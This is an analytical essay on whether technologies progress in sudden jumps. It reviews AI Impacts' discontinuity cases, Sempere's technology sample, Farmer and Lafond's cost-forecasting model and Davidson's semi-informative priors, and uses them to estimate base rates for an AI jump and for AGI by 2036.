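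Book output was 180 years ahead of trend in 1500 and 138 years ahead in 1550. But it was also 161 years ahead in 900 and 134 years ahead in 1200, long before the printing press, so the later leads are weak evidence that printing caused a jump. The change in growth rate is clearer, as output doubled every 104 years before the press and every 43 years after it.

In the study that compiled the data, universities, monasteries and the growth of towns explained almost 60% of the variation in medieval book production, so the trend before Gutenberg wasn't really a trend in technology either. After Gutenberg, ordinary buyers became much more important.

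English book prices fell sharply around 1350, possibly because paper replaced parchment, and again after the printing press arrived. Printing looks like a jump compared with prices between the two drops, but if the trend starts before the first drop, printing could be the next step in a long decline. The historian who collected the prices found only 32 from before 1450, so AI Impacts doesn't reach a firm conclusion.

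Penicillin is just as famous, but AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) finds no jump equal to ten years of progress in American syphilis deaths or cases. The drug went into mass production in the United States between 1942 and 1944 and quickly became the preferred treatment for syphilis. The sharpest fall in deaths equalled only five years of progress and came around 1940, two years before the country had enough of its own penicillin to treat even ten patients. The government had begun a national campaign against syphilis in 1938, which may explain part of the fall.

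Deaths can be slow to reflect a new cure. Before penicillin, syphilis killed about 10% of the people who caught it, but it could take up to 40 years to do so (Peterman and Kidd, *Trends in Deaths due to Syphilis, United States, 1968—2015*). Many of the people who died in the 1940s must have caught it decades earlier, so even a perfect cure for new infections would have reduced deaths gradually.

But penicillin may not have been a jump in cure rates either. The older treatment, arsenic and bismuth, reportedly cured more than 90% of the patients who completed it. It took about a year and could be seriously toxic, though, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough to be cured. Penicillin took about eight days, which was a huge improvement for patients, but the arsenic drug Salvarsan had improved on mercury by a similar amount in 1910. AI Impacts tentatively concludes that penicillin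 was not far ahead of this already fast trend.

### Sorting the causes

Nuclear weapons and superconductors are the best examples of a new physical principle or a new class of material causing a jump. The telegraph is a partial example, since electricity replaced ships for carrying messages. But most new principles don't cause jumps. Jet engines raised the rate of progress in land speed from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year, yet no record was ten years ahead of the long-run trend. Grace looked at a list of basic scientific advances, about 70 of which were from the twentieth century and comparable in importance to the new superconductors. She thinks far fewer than 70 immediately led to a new capability.

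Thresholds explain the jump in Atlantic crossing speed better than they explain the bomb. The Wright brothers' first airplane had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour. If it had been able to cross the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and no airplane had the range to cross until 1919, when airplanes were about four times as fast as the best liners. The first flight across therefore added 16 years of gradual improvement in airplanes to the crossing record all at once.

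Missiles had to meet an even higher threshold. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it must start at about 7,000 knots or more to cross the Atlantic. The fastest airplane in AI Impacts' transatlantic record at the time flew at 288 knots, so the first missile to cross was bound to break the record by an enormous margin. Grace points out that someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted this. Four of the ten events behind the large robust jumps are Atlantic crossings, so thresholds of this kind account for a good part of the list.

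Several other jumps occurred in measures that hardly anyone was trying to improve. The Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles into the air, when the previous known record was about one mile. The Germans built it to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, not to reach high altitudes, and they accepted a small shell, poor accuracy and a barrel that needed frequent replacement. Grace suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time but hadn't been worth building. The same is true of the *Great Eastern*, which apparently never filled its cargo holds, and probably of the Pyramid of Djoser.

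The evidence that a surge of spending can cause a jump is weaker. The Manhattan Project is the only clear case of such a surge, and the money seems to have affected the date of the bomb more than its power. The Pyramid of Djoser might be a second case, if the pharaoh spent far more than earlier builders had.

Some jumps don't fit any of these explanations neatly. The George Washington Bridge used a new theory of bridge design that allowed a much thinner deck, and it also crossed a stretch of water that very many people wanted to cross. Grace isn't sure which mattered more. There are only ten events, and researchers assigned their causes after the fact, so it is impossible to say how much any of these conditions raises the chance of a jump.

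### Which kinds of measure jump

AI Impacts sorted its 38 trends by what they measure. A feature, such as the size of a ship, is something desirable that isn't the technology's main purpose. A performance measure, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day, comes close to that purpose. AI Impacts also separated usable products from technical quantities, such as the energy of a particle accelerator. The remaining trends include total book production, deaths from syphilis and the cost-effectiveness of explosives.

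| Type of measure | Trends | With a jump | With a large jump | Jumps per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 13 (81%) | 11 (69%) | 4.6 |
| Technical features | 8 | 4 (50%) | 3 (38%) | 1.0 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 (33%) | 0 | 0.3 |
| All others | 8 | 1 (13%) | 1 (13%) | 0.6 |

Product features account for 73 of the 88 jumps. The one trend with jumps in the last row is the output of books.

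In the table, jumps appear to be rarer in the things people most want to improve. *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (Grace, 2015) gives two possible reasons. One is that people start a project as soon as it becomes a reasonable deal, so nobody gets to start one that is suddenly a fantastic deal. The other is that people search hardest for improvements in what they care about, and there are usually plenty of small ones to find.

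She doubts that the first reason applies to the bomb. A few years before 1945, most physicists didn't think nuclear weapons were possible, so nobody had been waiting for the price to fall. The second reason fits the cost figures better, but she sees a possible exception. One airplane could deliver an atomic bomb, while the same explosive power in ordinary bombs needed many airplanes and crews, which cost much more than the bombs. The full cost of destroying a target may therefore have fallen more abruptly than the cost of the explosive.

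The table is based on few trends. With six performance measures, a single trend changes the share by 17 percentage points. If the type of measure made no difference, a gap as wide as the one between product features and product performance would arise by chance about one time in twenty. That estimate assumes the trends are independent, but several overlap.

A bigger problem is that the measures people care about most are often the ones with the worst data. AI Impacts had too few prices to calculate a jump in the cost-effectiveness of explosives, and no ready figures for the overall burden of syphilis treatment. Trends with so little data could hardly have shown a jump. There are good reasons to expect the pattern, but in 2020 Grace still listed it among the questions she hoped someone would investigate.

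### Can another measure explain a jump away?

If nuclear weapons jumped in power per kilogram but not in power per dollar, someone who believes in gradual progress can choose the second measure and conclude that nothing unusual happened. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this objection in a September 2021 exchange with Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano had argued that nearly all important technologies improve gradually and that nuclear weapons were about the most extreme exception he found plausible. Yudkowsky said that some graph would surely make even the atomic bomb look like business as usual, especially one that showed destruction per dollar spent by the whole industry. He suspected that people who like smooth graphs look for measures that happen to be smooth.

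Christiano replied that he and others had looked at every case they could find, rather than handpicking the smooth ones. He asked for a technology other than nuclear weapons that had changed the world so suddenly. Yudkowsky suggested the Wright brothers' airplane, but Christiano thought it had needed a lot of improvement before it mattered. He agreed that the bomb was more abrupt than almost anything else, but thought it would have needed a few more years and tens of billions more dollars to clearly beat conventional weapons on destruction per dollar.

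Yudkowsky and Christiano had a similar argument about the board game Go. Yudkowsky worried that someone had picked a measure of playing strength in hindsight because it made a recent advance by a computer program look predictable. Christiano answered that his graph dated from 2014, before the advance. This is a good reply because nobody could have picked the measure to fit an advance that hadn't happened yet.

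The choice of time window raises the same problem. AI Impacts gets jumps of 12 and 13 years for two early jet cars if it splits the land speed records into several shorter trends, but the first jet cars were less than ten years ahead of the trend in all the records. For printing, the result depends on whether the trend begins before or after paper. In the comments on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, one participant listed Gutenberg's press as a big jump and suggested that Europeans had applied Chinese methods to a much simpler alphabet. Another replied that European printers had almost certainly had no contact with Chinese ones, that Gutenberg's way of mass-producing type had no Chinese precedent, and that water-powered mills had been making paper cheap since the thirteenth century. Someone who sees paper and the press as one long development has a reason to start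 the trend earlier, which makes the jump in price doubtful.

Yudkowsky is right that "progress is smooth on some measure" is too weak a claim to be interesting, since a determined person could find such a measure for almost anything. A jump on one measure still matters when progress on another is smooth. The atomic bomb greatly increased the explosive power one airplane could carry, which mattered to an air force planning a raid in 1945 whatever the bomb cost. Forecasters can avoid picking a measure to fit their conclusion by choosing the measure and the time window before they look at the data. AI Impacts mostly couldn't do this, because it usually started from a suspected jump.

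## Estimates from technologies not chosen for their jumps

AI Impacts usually began with a suspected jump, so its collection can't show how often an ordinary technology jumps. Two other approaches avoid this problem. Nuño Sempere took technologies from a list that other people had compiled for other reasons and judged whether each had ever jumped. His sample implies a rate of roughly 0.1% a year. Other researchers collected cost records for dozens of products and measured how far costs deviated from their trends, without deciding whether any particular movement was a jump. These records describe ordinary deviations well but cover too few years to reveal much about unusually large ones.

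### Fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list

In 2020 Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology. The list's editors probably weren't thinking about jumps, so he expected it to be close to a random sample. He read about each technology, mostly in its Wikipedia article, and judged for himself whether it had jumped. He didn't require numerical data because he wanted a prior for all jumps, not only those that someone had measured.

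He concluded that 19 of the 50 had jumped, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. He also rated the size of the 32 definite or possible jumps.

| Size of jump | Number | Technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Big | 12 (24%) | Aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminum, radar, radio, automobiles, transistors, polymerase chain reaction (PCR, a method of copying DNA) |
| Medium | 9 (18%) | Cryptography, glass, railroads, water supply and sanitation, diesel cars, automation, television, steam engines, clocks |
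| Small | 11 (22%) | Cycling, furniture, robotics, candles, sound recording, submarines, batteries, multitrack recording, paper, telescopes, wind power |
| Probably none | 18 (36%) | Ceramics, film, photography, telephones, condoms, roller coasters and 12 others |

Sempere judged which jumps were "big" by impression, without setting a threshold in years of progress. He guessed that about a third of the 12 would pass Grace's test, which requires a robust jump worth at least 100 years of progress. That would be 4 of the 50, or 8%. He thought this test was too strict where data are poor, and was surprised that the fall in book prices after Gutenberg had failed it. His prior for a big jump at some point in a technology's history therefore ranges from 8% to 24%, depending on how strictly "big" is defined.

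Sempere suspected that his interest in jumps had led him to find too many, and suggested averaging several people's ratings. The list may also overrepresent technologies that jumped, because Wikipedia editors are more likely to write the history of something that became important. But it also includes two technologies that had little opportunity to jump: perpetual motion machines, which have never worked, and nanotechnology, which in Sempere's view had hardly started.

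He brought up the sample again in a later online discussion of AI, where other people kept using 5%. One participant thought 24% was reasonable for a big jump at some point in a field's history but disputed several of the 12 cases. For petroleum, the participant said it wasn't clear what had jumped. People began using much more oil after 1850, but that doesn't mean they suddenly became much better at heating homes or traveling. Henry Ford sped up car production enormously, but cars had only just become a commercial product, so few people had been trying to make them quickly.

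The transistor looks like the weakest case. Sempere meant the MOSFET, the type of transistor in almost all modern computer chips. The first MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than existing transistors, and their size advantage took decades to develop. Another participant pointed out that computations per dollar rose at practically the same rate before and after the MOSFET's invention. If half of the 12 cases failed this kind of check, the share with a big jump would be 12%, still within Sempere's range.

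### What caused the jumps in the sample

*Added techprior database* (Sempere 2020) gives a line or two of explanation for most of the technologies. Some of the causes also appear among AI Impacts' ten events. Aluminum became cheap because of two new industrial processes, Bayer and Hall–Héroult. A new kind of nozzle invented by Gustaf de Laval raised the efficiency of rockets from 2% to 64%.

War and government spending are more prominent in Sempere's examples than in AI Impacts' list, where the Manhattan Project was the only clear case of a surge in spending. Several countries developed radar extremely fast and in relative secrecy during the Second World War. Germany's V-2 missile program cost about as much as the Manhattan Project, and Sempere dates the jump in spaceflight to the start of the space race.

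Sempere credits a few jumps to unusually capable people, such as the Wright brothers, who he thinks were more analytical than anyone who had tried to fly before them. When their first glider produced only about half the lift they expected and their second did even worse, they built a wind tunnel and tested 200 wing designs. They found errors in the accepted calculations, and in 1902 they flew their third glider hundreds of times.

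Industrialization explains several of the smaller jumps. A bottle-making machine introduced in 1905 produced 17,280 bottles a day with two men per 12-hour shift, while six men and boys working by hand made 2,880. The machine made nine times as many bottles per worker and cut the cost of a gross from $1.80 to between 10 and 12 cents. Sempere attributes better sanitation after about 1850 mainly to a public decision to deal with the problem, and radio telescopes to luck. The dandy horse, a pedal-less forerunner of the bicycle, could have been invented much earlier but appeared when horses were scarce.

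These explanations are plausible, but they don't make jumps easier to predict. Industrialization changed the manufacture of most goods, yet Sempere rates its effect on glass as medium and on candles and paper as small. To learn whether wartime spending makes a jump more likely, we would also need to know how many technologies received such spending but didn't jump.

### From waiting times to a yearly rate

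Sempere (2020), in *Techprior database broad vs specific categories*, added the year of the first big jump for each of the 12 technologies. The average wait from a technology's first record to its first big jump was 1,055 years, or a rate of about 0.1% a year. He thought this was misleading because some of the histories are extremely long, such as petroleum's, which starts in 2000 BC. Printing also had the only big jump in the sample before 1850, so the rate has probably not been constant.

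He therefore counted years only from 1750, around the start of the Industrial Revolution, for any technology older than that. He had to leave out printing because its jump came in 1450.

| Technology | Start of the clock | First big jump | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCR | 1971 | 1984 | 13 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1914 | 1945 | 31 |
| Transistors | 1925 | 1957 | 32 |
| Radar | 1887 | 1934 | 47 |
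| Radio | 1892 | 1957 | 65 |
| Spaceflight | 1865 | 1957 | 92 |
| Petroleum | 1750 | 1850 | 100 |
| Aluminum | 1750 | 1886 | 136 |
| Rockets | 1750 | 1888 | 138 |
| Aviation | 1750 | 1902 | 152 |
| Automobiles | 1750 | 1913 | 163 |

The average of these 11 waits is 88 years, which Sempere converted into a roughly 1% chance of a jump each year for a technology that jumps at some point. He warned that this step doesn't account for other possibilities, such as a minimum wait after a technology is invented or a rate that changes as the technology ages.

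The dates are also uncertain. Counting from the discovery of fission in 1938 would make the wait for nuclear weapons seven years instead of 31. Sempere dates the jump in radio to the cheap transistor sets of the 1950s, but also lists Guglielmo Marconi's work about half a century earlier as a possible jump. Five of the waits depend on the choice of 1750. The other six average 47 years, which would imply about 2% a year.

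A larger problem arises if someone applies the 1% to a technology that may never jump. The average covers only technologies that did. Someone who estimated how long light bulbs last by averaging only the ones that had already burned out would make the same mistake, since the bulbs still working have lasted longer than that average implies. The usual correction is to divide the number of events by all the years in which one could have happened:

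yearly rate = number of jumps ÷ (years before each jump + years watched without a jump)

The 11 technologies with big jumps went a total of 969 years before having them. If we assume that each of the 38 without a big jump had 200 years in which to have one, they add 7,600 years. The rate is then 11 ÷ 8,569, or about 0.13% a year, roughly a ninth of the uncorrected figure.

Two hundred years is a reasonable assumption. The start dates in Sempere's database suggest that these 38 technologies averaged about 225 years each between 1750 and 2020, which would give a rate of 0.12%. Even with only 100 years each, the rate would be 0.23%.

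Sempere used a different method to account for technologies that never jump. He multiplied the 1% by a roughly 10% chance that a technology ever has a large robust jump, and got 0.1% a year for a technology about which nothing else is known. This is close to the corrected figure of 0.13% and to AI Impacts' average of 0.1% a year per trend.

The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the 0.13% counts every jump that Sempere rated as big, while his 0.1% is meant to cover only the third or so that would pass AI Impacts' test, and a third of 0.13% is about 0.04%. AI Impacts' selection of trends also raises its figure. So 0.1% a year is more likely to be too high than too low for a large robust jump in an ordinary technology.

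### Broad and narrow categories

A researcher from AI Impacts commented that its figure of 32% applies to trends that had already passed some selection, while Sempere started from technologies in general. His 24% is therefore roughly the share of technologies that would look promising enough to investigate, and someone still has to estimate how many of those have a large robust jump.

The studies overlap enough for a rough check. AI Impacts had investigated eight of Sempere's technologies, seven of which he rated as having big jumps. AI Impacts found jumps in three of those seven, all large and robust. That is 43%, somewhat more than the one-third Sempere assumed. Applying this share to his 12 big jumps would give about 5 technologies in 50 instead of 4.

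The researcher's main concern was that the categories differ in breadth. Robotics includes many technologies, while condoms are a single product. If a field has 20 separate parts and each has a 2% chance of ever jumping, the chance that at least one jumps is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%. A rate based on broad fields could therefore greatly exaggerate how often any particular technology jumps.

AI may be better thought of as one of these broad fields, in which case the higher rate could be the right one. But many of the jumps included in that rate would then be in areas that matter little for safety. For example, the researcher said that a jump in diagnosing cancer wouldn't be worrying, but one in predicting geopolitics might be.

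Sempere replied that eight cases are too few to conclude much. If the true rate were 32%, three jumps in eight cases would occur 27% of the time, so the result is consistent with that rate. He also suggested that broad fields might not jump more often, because although they have more places where a jump could happen, an advance in one part makes less difference to the whole. He then sorted his 50 technologies by breadth, and his percentages imply that 21 were broad and 29 narrow.

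| Largest jump | Broad categories | Narrow categories |
|---|---|---|
| Big | 24% | 24% |
| Medium | 29% | 10% |
| Small | 14% | 28% |
| None | 33% | 38% |

Big jumps are equally common among broad and narrow technologies, at 24% of each, while medium jumps are more common among broad ones. This is a weak test, because only five broad technologies and seven narrow ones had big jumps. Sempere may also have required a larger change before calling a jump big in a broad field, which would hide any difference. The AI Impacts researcher's concern is still a good reason not to apply the 24% to something as specific as the score on one AI benchmark.

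### Adjusting the prior for AI

For AI, Sempere raised the chance of a large robust jump from about 10% to about 30%, and the yearly rate, if there is such a jump, from 1% to perhaps 2%. One reason was that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, might have been a jump, though other readers disputed this. He said the adjustment was not principled, drew on his experience as a forecaster and could change substantially with more thought. He added that the numbers might apply only while humans do the research.

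The two numbers can be combined into the chance of a jump within n years:

chance = chance of ever jumping × (1 − (1 − yearly rate)^n)

Over ten years, the unadjusted prior gives 0.1 × (1 − 0.99^10), or about 1%. The AI-adjusted prior gives 0.3 × (1 − 0.98^10), or about 5.5%. The adjustment raises the estimate almost sixfold, so most of the 5.5% comes from Sempere's judgment about AI in 2020 rather than from the 50 technologies.

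The 5.5% covers a jump at any time in the decade, so the chance of a jump just before AGI is smaller. For any particular three-year period near the start of the forecast, the same formula gives 0.3 × (1 − 0.98^3), or about 1.8%. The participant who accepted the 24% made this point to defend the 5% that Sempere had challenged. A field can have a 24% chance of jumping at some point in its history and a much lower chance of jumping when AI reaches roughly human level.

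The chance of a jump also depends on how long a field has already gone without one. Under the unadjusted prior, a new technology has a 10% chance of being one that jumps. After 64 years without a jump, that chance falls to about 5.5%, and the chance of a jump in the next ten years falls from 1% to about 0.5%. Sixty-four years is the time between the Dartmouth workshop in 1956 and Sempere's estimate in 2020. Sempere's 30% doesn't need the same correction if he meant it as his 2020 view of AI's future, as seems likely.

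### Costs as a random walk

AI Impacts and Sempere both had to decide whether each advance was a jump. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, avoided that decision by measuring how far costs usually end up from what a simple trend would have predicted. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, chosen mainly because the data were available, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly been falling.

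They built on a 2013 study by Béla Nagy and colleagues, which tested several forecasting rules on nearly the same data. The two best rules were a generalized version of Moore's law, in which a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, and Wright's law, in which it falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. In a passage that *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes, Nagy and colleagues report that technological progress is forecastable. The square root of the logarithmic error grew in proportion to how far ahead they forecast, typically by 2.5% a year.

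A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than Moore's. The two rules also tended to be wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts, so a technology that is ahead of its trend over time is usually ahead of its trend in production too.

Farmer and Lafond used the version based on time. If y(t) is the logarithm of the cost in year t, their basic model is:

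y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs are falling, and n(t) is a random surprise. This model is called a random walk with drift. Because it uses logarithms, a given percentage change counts the same whether the product costs $1,000 or $1.

An alternative to a random walk is a fixed trend line, with costs scattered around it. Suppose a product usually gets 10% cheaper each year, but one year it gets 40% cheaper. With a fixed line, we would expect its cost to return to the line, so progress should almost stop for a few years. With a random walk, the usual 10% a year continues from the new, lower cost, so the trend lines before and after the jump are parallel. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially over short periods, which suggests that technologies tend to keep the gains they make in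 a good year.

### Testing the model on the past

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by making forecasts from past years, using only the data from before each forecast. They estimated a technology's average rate of progress and its usual variation from the five most recent yearly changes, forecast its cost in each later year, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They repeated this for every technology and every possible starting year, which produced 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead. American milk has by far the longest record and accounts for about a fifth of the forecasts, but giving each technology equal weight made no important difference.

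The model predicts how quickly the errors should grow. For a forecast h years ahead based on m past changes, the average squared error, measured in units of the technology's squared yearly variation, should be:

(m − 1) ÷ (m − 3) × (h + h² ÷ m)

The h inside the brackets comes from the surprises that accumulate each year. The h² ÷ m comes from error in estimating the average rate of progress, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. The two terms are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back, and beyond that the second term is larger. With five past changes, the typical error at 20 years should be about nine times the error at one year.

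The real errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond explained the difference by assuming that 63% of one year's surprise repeats in the next, so a cost that falls unexpectedly far this year will tend to fall faster than usual next year too. They chose 63% because it matched the errors, so the match does not independently confirm their explanation. Still, the same number worked for all 20 forecast lengths, which was not guaranteed. There were also signs that beyond 11 years, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

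Forecasts improved when Farmer and Lafond used more past data, up to the 16 yearly changes they tested in detail. If rates of progress often changed permanently, old data should have made the forecasts worse. This result seems to conflict with Grace's quick count, which found a fairly sharp change of rate in 15 of 38 trends. The two findings probably differ because the cost records are short, averaging 19 years, while many of AI Impacts' trends cover a century or more. Farmer and Lafond note that computers have improved faster than exponentially over long periods, so a steady rate may be a good approximation only for about 50 years or less.

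### From a jump to a range of deviations

Dividing the model's yearly variation by the average yearly change expresses it in years of progress. The result is about half a year for transistors, one year for DNA sequencing and a year and a half for solar modules. These technologies improve at very different speeds, with costs falling by about 57% a year for DNA sequencing and 10% for solar modules. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are generally also more variable, and they knew of no reason to expect this in advance.

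Farmer and Lafond's main example is solar modules. The price of a watt of solar capacity fell from $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) to $0.82 in 2013. They used 33 yearly changes to forecast that the price would probably keep falling by about 10% a year, with roughly a 5% chance that it would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. Their formula gives a central forecast of about 15 cents for 2030, with a 95% range from about 2 cents to $1.18.

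The same formula gives the chance that, after a given number of years, solar modules will be at least ten years ahead of their trend, which is the size of a moderate discontinuity.

| Years after 2013 | Typical deviation, in years of progress | Chance of being at least ten years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | less than one in a million |
| 5 | 4.7 | 2% |
| 10 | 7.3 | 8% |
| 17 | 10.3 | 17% |

It would be fairly ordinary for a technology to be ten years ahead of trend after 17 years, but almost impossible for it to get that far ahead in a single year. A forecaster who compared only the start and end of the 17 years could mistake an ordinary run of faster-than-trend years for a jump.

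The model can also estimate when a technology will reach a goal. Suppose a rival source of power costs a third as much as solar modules in 2013 and its price never changes. The trend reaches that price after 11 years, in 2024, so the chance that solar is cheaper by then is 50%. The chance is about 10% after five years and 72% after 17. A forecaster who gives only the date when the trend line crosses the goal hides how widely the actual date could vary.

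The tiny chance in the first row of the table is the weak point, because it assumes that very large surprises follow the same bell-shaped curve as ordinary ones. Farmer and Lafond tested whether extreme surprises are more common than that curve predicts and found little evidence that they are. But their data on 53 technologies contain only about 950 year-to-year changes. If large robust jumps happened at a rate of 0.1% a year, we would expect about one in that many changes, and the chance of seeing none would be almost 40%. We therefore can't tell from these data whether such jumps never happen or are as common as AI Impacts and Sempere estimate.

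Farmer and Lafond report several clear trend breaks in their data. They didn't model these separately, but the breaks contribute to the measured errors. They think breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

### What cost data can miss

Prices don't measure every kind of progress. Television sets, for example, became much better as well as cheaper. Making power stations cleaner and safer raised the cost of electricity, which can look like a lack of progress. Farmer and Lafond wanted to correct for such changes but found that it would take too much work.

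Yearly averages also make sudden changes look gradual. If a price halves on 1 July and stays there, the average for that year falls by a quarter, and the rest of the drop appears the following year. Farmer and Lafond mention averaging as one possible reason surprises in their data seem to persist.

Their collection is not a random sample of technologies either. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals, and only five, all computer hardware or DNA sequencing, improve at anything like the speed of AI. Another 13 were dropped because their costs were not clearly falling, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. The results therefore apply to technologies that were already improving steadily.

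Most importantly, a cost record can begin only after someone has a product to sell. The first airplane flight and the first copying of DNA by PCR could not appear as sudden drops in price, because there was no earlier price to compare them with. Even when an older version of the product exists, the record may start too late. Aluminum is in both collections. Sempere rates its 1886 jump as big, while Farmer and Lafond's data show its price falling by about 2% a year. But they have only 40 years of aluminum prices, and their chemical data come from a book published in 1972, so the record probably begins more than 40 years after the jump.

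## How long ambitious technologies took, and the AGI dates this implies

Cost records begin only once a product exists, so they can't show how long people worked before the first version appeared. AGI forecasts have to estimate that wait. In March 2021 Davidson published a detailed attempt to do so from the outside view. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, and he thought reasonable assumptions could give anything from 1% to 18%.

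Davidson calls his method "semi-informative priors". An uninformative prior assumes the forecaster knows only that AGI hasn't happened yet. Davidson adds some general knowledge, mainly about how long ambitious research takes, but leaves out how AI works and how good it has become.

### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. He assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that before any observations, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The probability of another sunrise is then (N + 1) ÷ (N + 2), which is 80% after three sunrises.

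The rule is easier to remember if we imagine two observations before the first real one, a success and a failure, which Davidson calls virtual observations. The chance of success on the next day is then the share of successes among all observations, real and virtual.

For AGI, each year of research counts as a trial, and this is the rule that turns 64 years of failure into a chance of 1/66 for the next year. There are 66 observations, including the two virtual ones, and only one of them is a success. Each further failure adds one to the 66, so the chance that all 16 years up to the end of 2036 fail is:

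65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 80%

That leaves 20% for AGI.

Davidson rejects this figure because the rule's initial probabilities are far too high. In 1956, based only on the two virtual observations, the rule gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. The following 64 years of failure only partly correct for this.

The early predictions also depend on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. With two-year trials, the chance of AGI in the first decade is 83%, and with one-month trials it is 99%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a summary of Davidson's report, makes the same complaint. If each trial lasts d years, the chance of success in the next m years after n years of failure is:

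m ÷ (n + m + d)

By 2020, the choice of d hardly matters. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 19.5% with two-year trials and 20.0% with one-month trials.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has also proposed a time-invariant version of Laplace's rule that doesn't depend on the trial length. When nothing has succeeded yet, it gives the same result as the original rule when d shrinks to zero, which is m ÷ (n + m). This gives 20% for 2036 and always implies an even chance that the remaining wait will be at least as long as the wait so far.

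The time-invariant rule avoids the arbitrary choice of trial length but is just as overoptimistic about new projects. It gives a project that started a year ago a 50% chance of finishing within the next year. Davidson compares this to seeing a month-old building and guessing that it will stand for another month, when we already know that most buildings last much longer. The reasoning works better for something that has lasted far longer than anyone expected, because its age is then the main evidence.

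### Replacing the 50%

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but treats four of its ingredients as choices: the first-trial probability, the number of virtual successes, the year in which to start counting, and what counts as a trial. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is:

1 ÷ (N + n/v)

The fewer virtual successes a forecaster assumes, the more each failure lowers the estimated chance of success. Suppose a forecaster starts with a yearly chance of 1/100 and then sees 50 years of failure. With one virtual success, the estimate drops to 1/150. With ten, it drops only to 1/105, which is a very small change after half a century without success. With a tenth of a virtual success, it drops to 1/600, even though 50 failures are not very surprising if the yearly chance was 1/100. Davidson prefers a value between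 0.5 and 1 and mostly uses 1.

With one virtual success, the chance of success in m more years after n failures has a simple form:

1 − (N + n − 1) ÷ (N + n + m − 1)

At the start of a project, when n is zero, this probability reaches 50% after N − 1 years. A first-trial probability of 1/100 therefore means an even chance of success within 99 years. This makes it easy to convert a typical waiting time into a first-trial probability.

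The start date matters less than one might expect. Suppose you arrive in an unfamiliar country and see no rain for ten days. If you initially thought rain was 50% likely each day, your estimate should fall to 1/12. If you started at 1/50, it should fall only to 1/60, because ten dry days are about what you expected. Similarly, someone who starts with a low first-trial probability for AGI learns little from a few decades of failure. It would take hundreds of failed years to change their estimate much.

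With a first-trial probability of 1/300, counting from 1956 gives a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting from 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain's became affordable, raises this to 4.8%. Counting from 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always tried to automate their work, lowers it to 0.2%, but this treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year of modern research. Davidson also weighted years by technological progress, using growth in French income per person as a guide. The seven thousand years before 1956 then count as only 139 modern years, and the chance is 3.1%.

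### Eleven waits with a median of 75 years

The first-trial probability matters most, and Davidson estimates it from four reference classes. He considers the most relevant class to be ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. In a supplement to his report, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, he lists ten examples from physics, chemistry, biology, medicine and engineering. Counting DNA twice gives eleven waits, whose median of 75 years and mean of 78 match the figures he reports.

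| Field | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1930: strong nuclear force unknown | 1945: first atomic bomb | 15 |
| Genetics | 1927: role of DNA unknown | 1957: link between DNA, RNA and proteins understood | 30 |
| Antibiotics | 1900: mostly folk remedies for infections | 1962: most of today's classes on the market | 62 |
| Flight | 1900: no sustained, controlled airplane flight | 1969: moon landing and jumbo jet | 69 |
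| Computing | 1945: first general-purpose digital computer | 2015: over 3 billion internet users | 70 |
| Particle physics | 1895: electron unknown | 1970: Standard Model complete | 75 |
| Electrification | 1880: process begins in the US and Britain | 1960: process ends | 80 |
| Chemistry | 1789: Lavoisier's list of elements | 1871: Mendeleev's periodic table | 82 |
| Genetic engineering | 1927: role of DNA unknown | 2020: rapid sequencing, synthesis and editing of DNA | 93 |
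| Solar power | 1881: first solar panel | 2017: 2.6% of the world's electricity | 136 |
| Steam power | 1712: Newcomen's engine | 1860: 80% of power in the US | 148 |

Few of these waits measure the time from setting a goal to first reaching it. Solar panels and steam engines already existed when their waits began, so those waits cover improvement and mass adoption. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, three years into the 69-year wait for flight. AGI, as Davidson defines it, would arrive with the first success at a competitive cost, which could come long before most people used it. In this respect, the list probably overstates the wait for AGI.

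In another respect, it may make the wait look too short. Nobody was trying to complete the Standard Model in 1895 or to get three billion people online in 1945. Researchers in these fields followed whatever looked promising, and we picked out the impressive results afterward. Davidson acknowledges that this kind of exploration may succeed more often than pursuing a goal chosen in advance, such as AGI.

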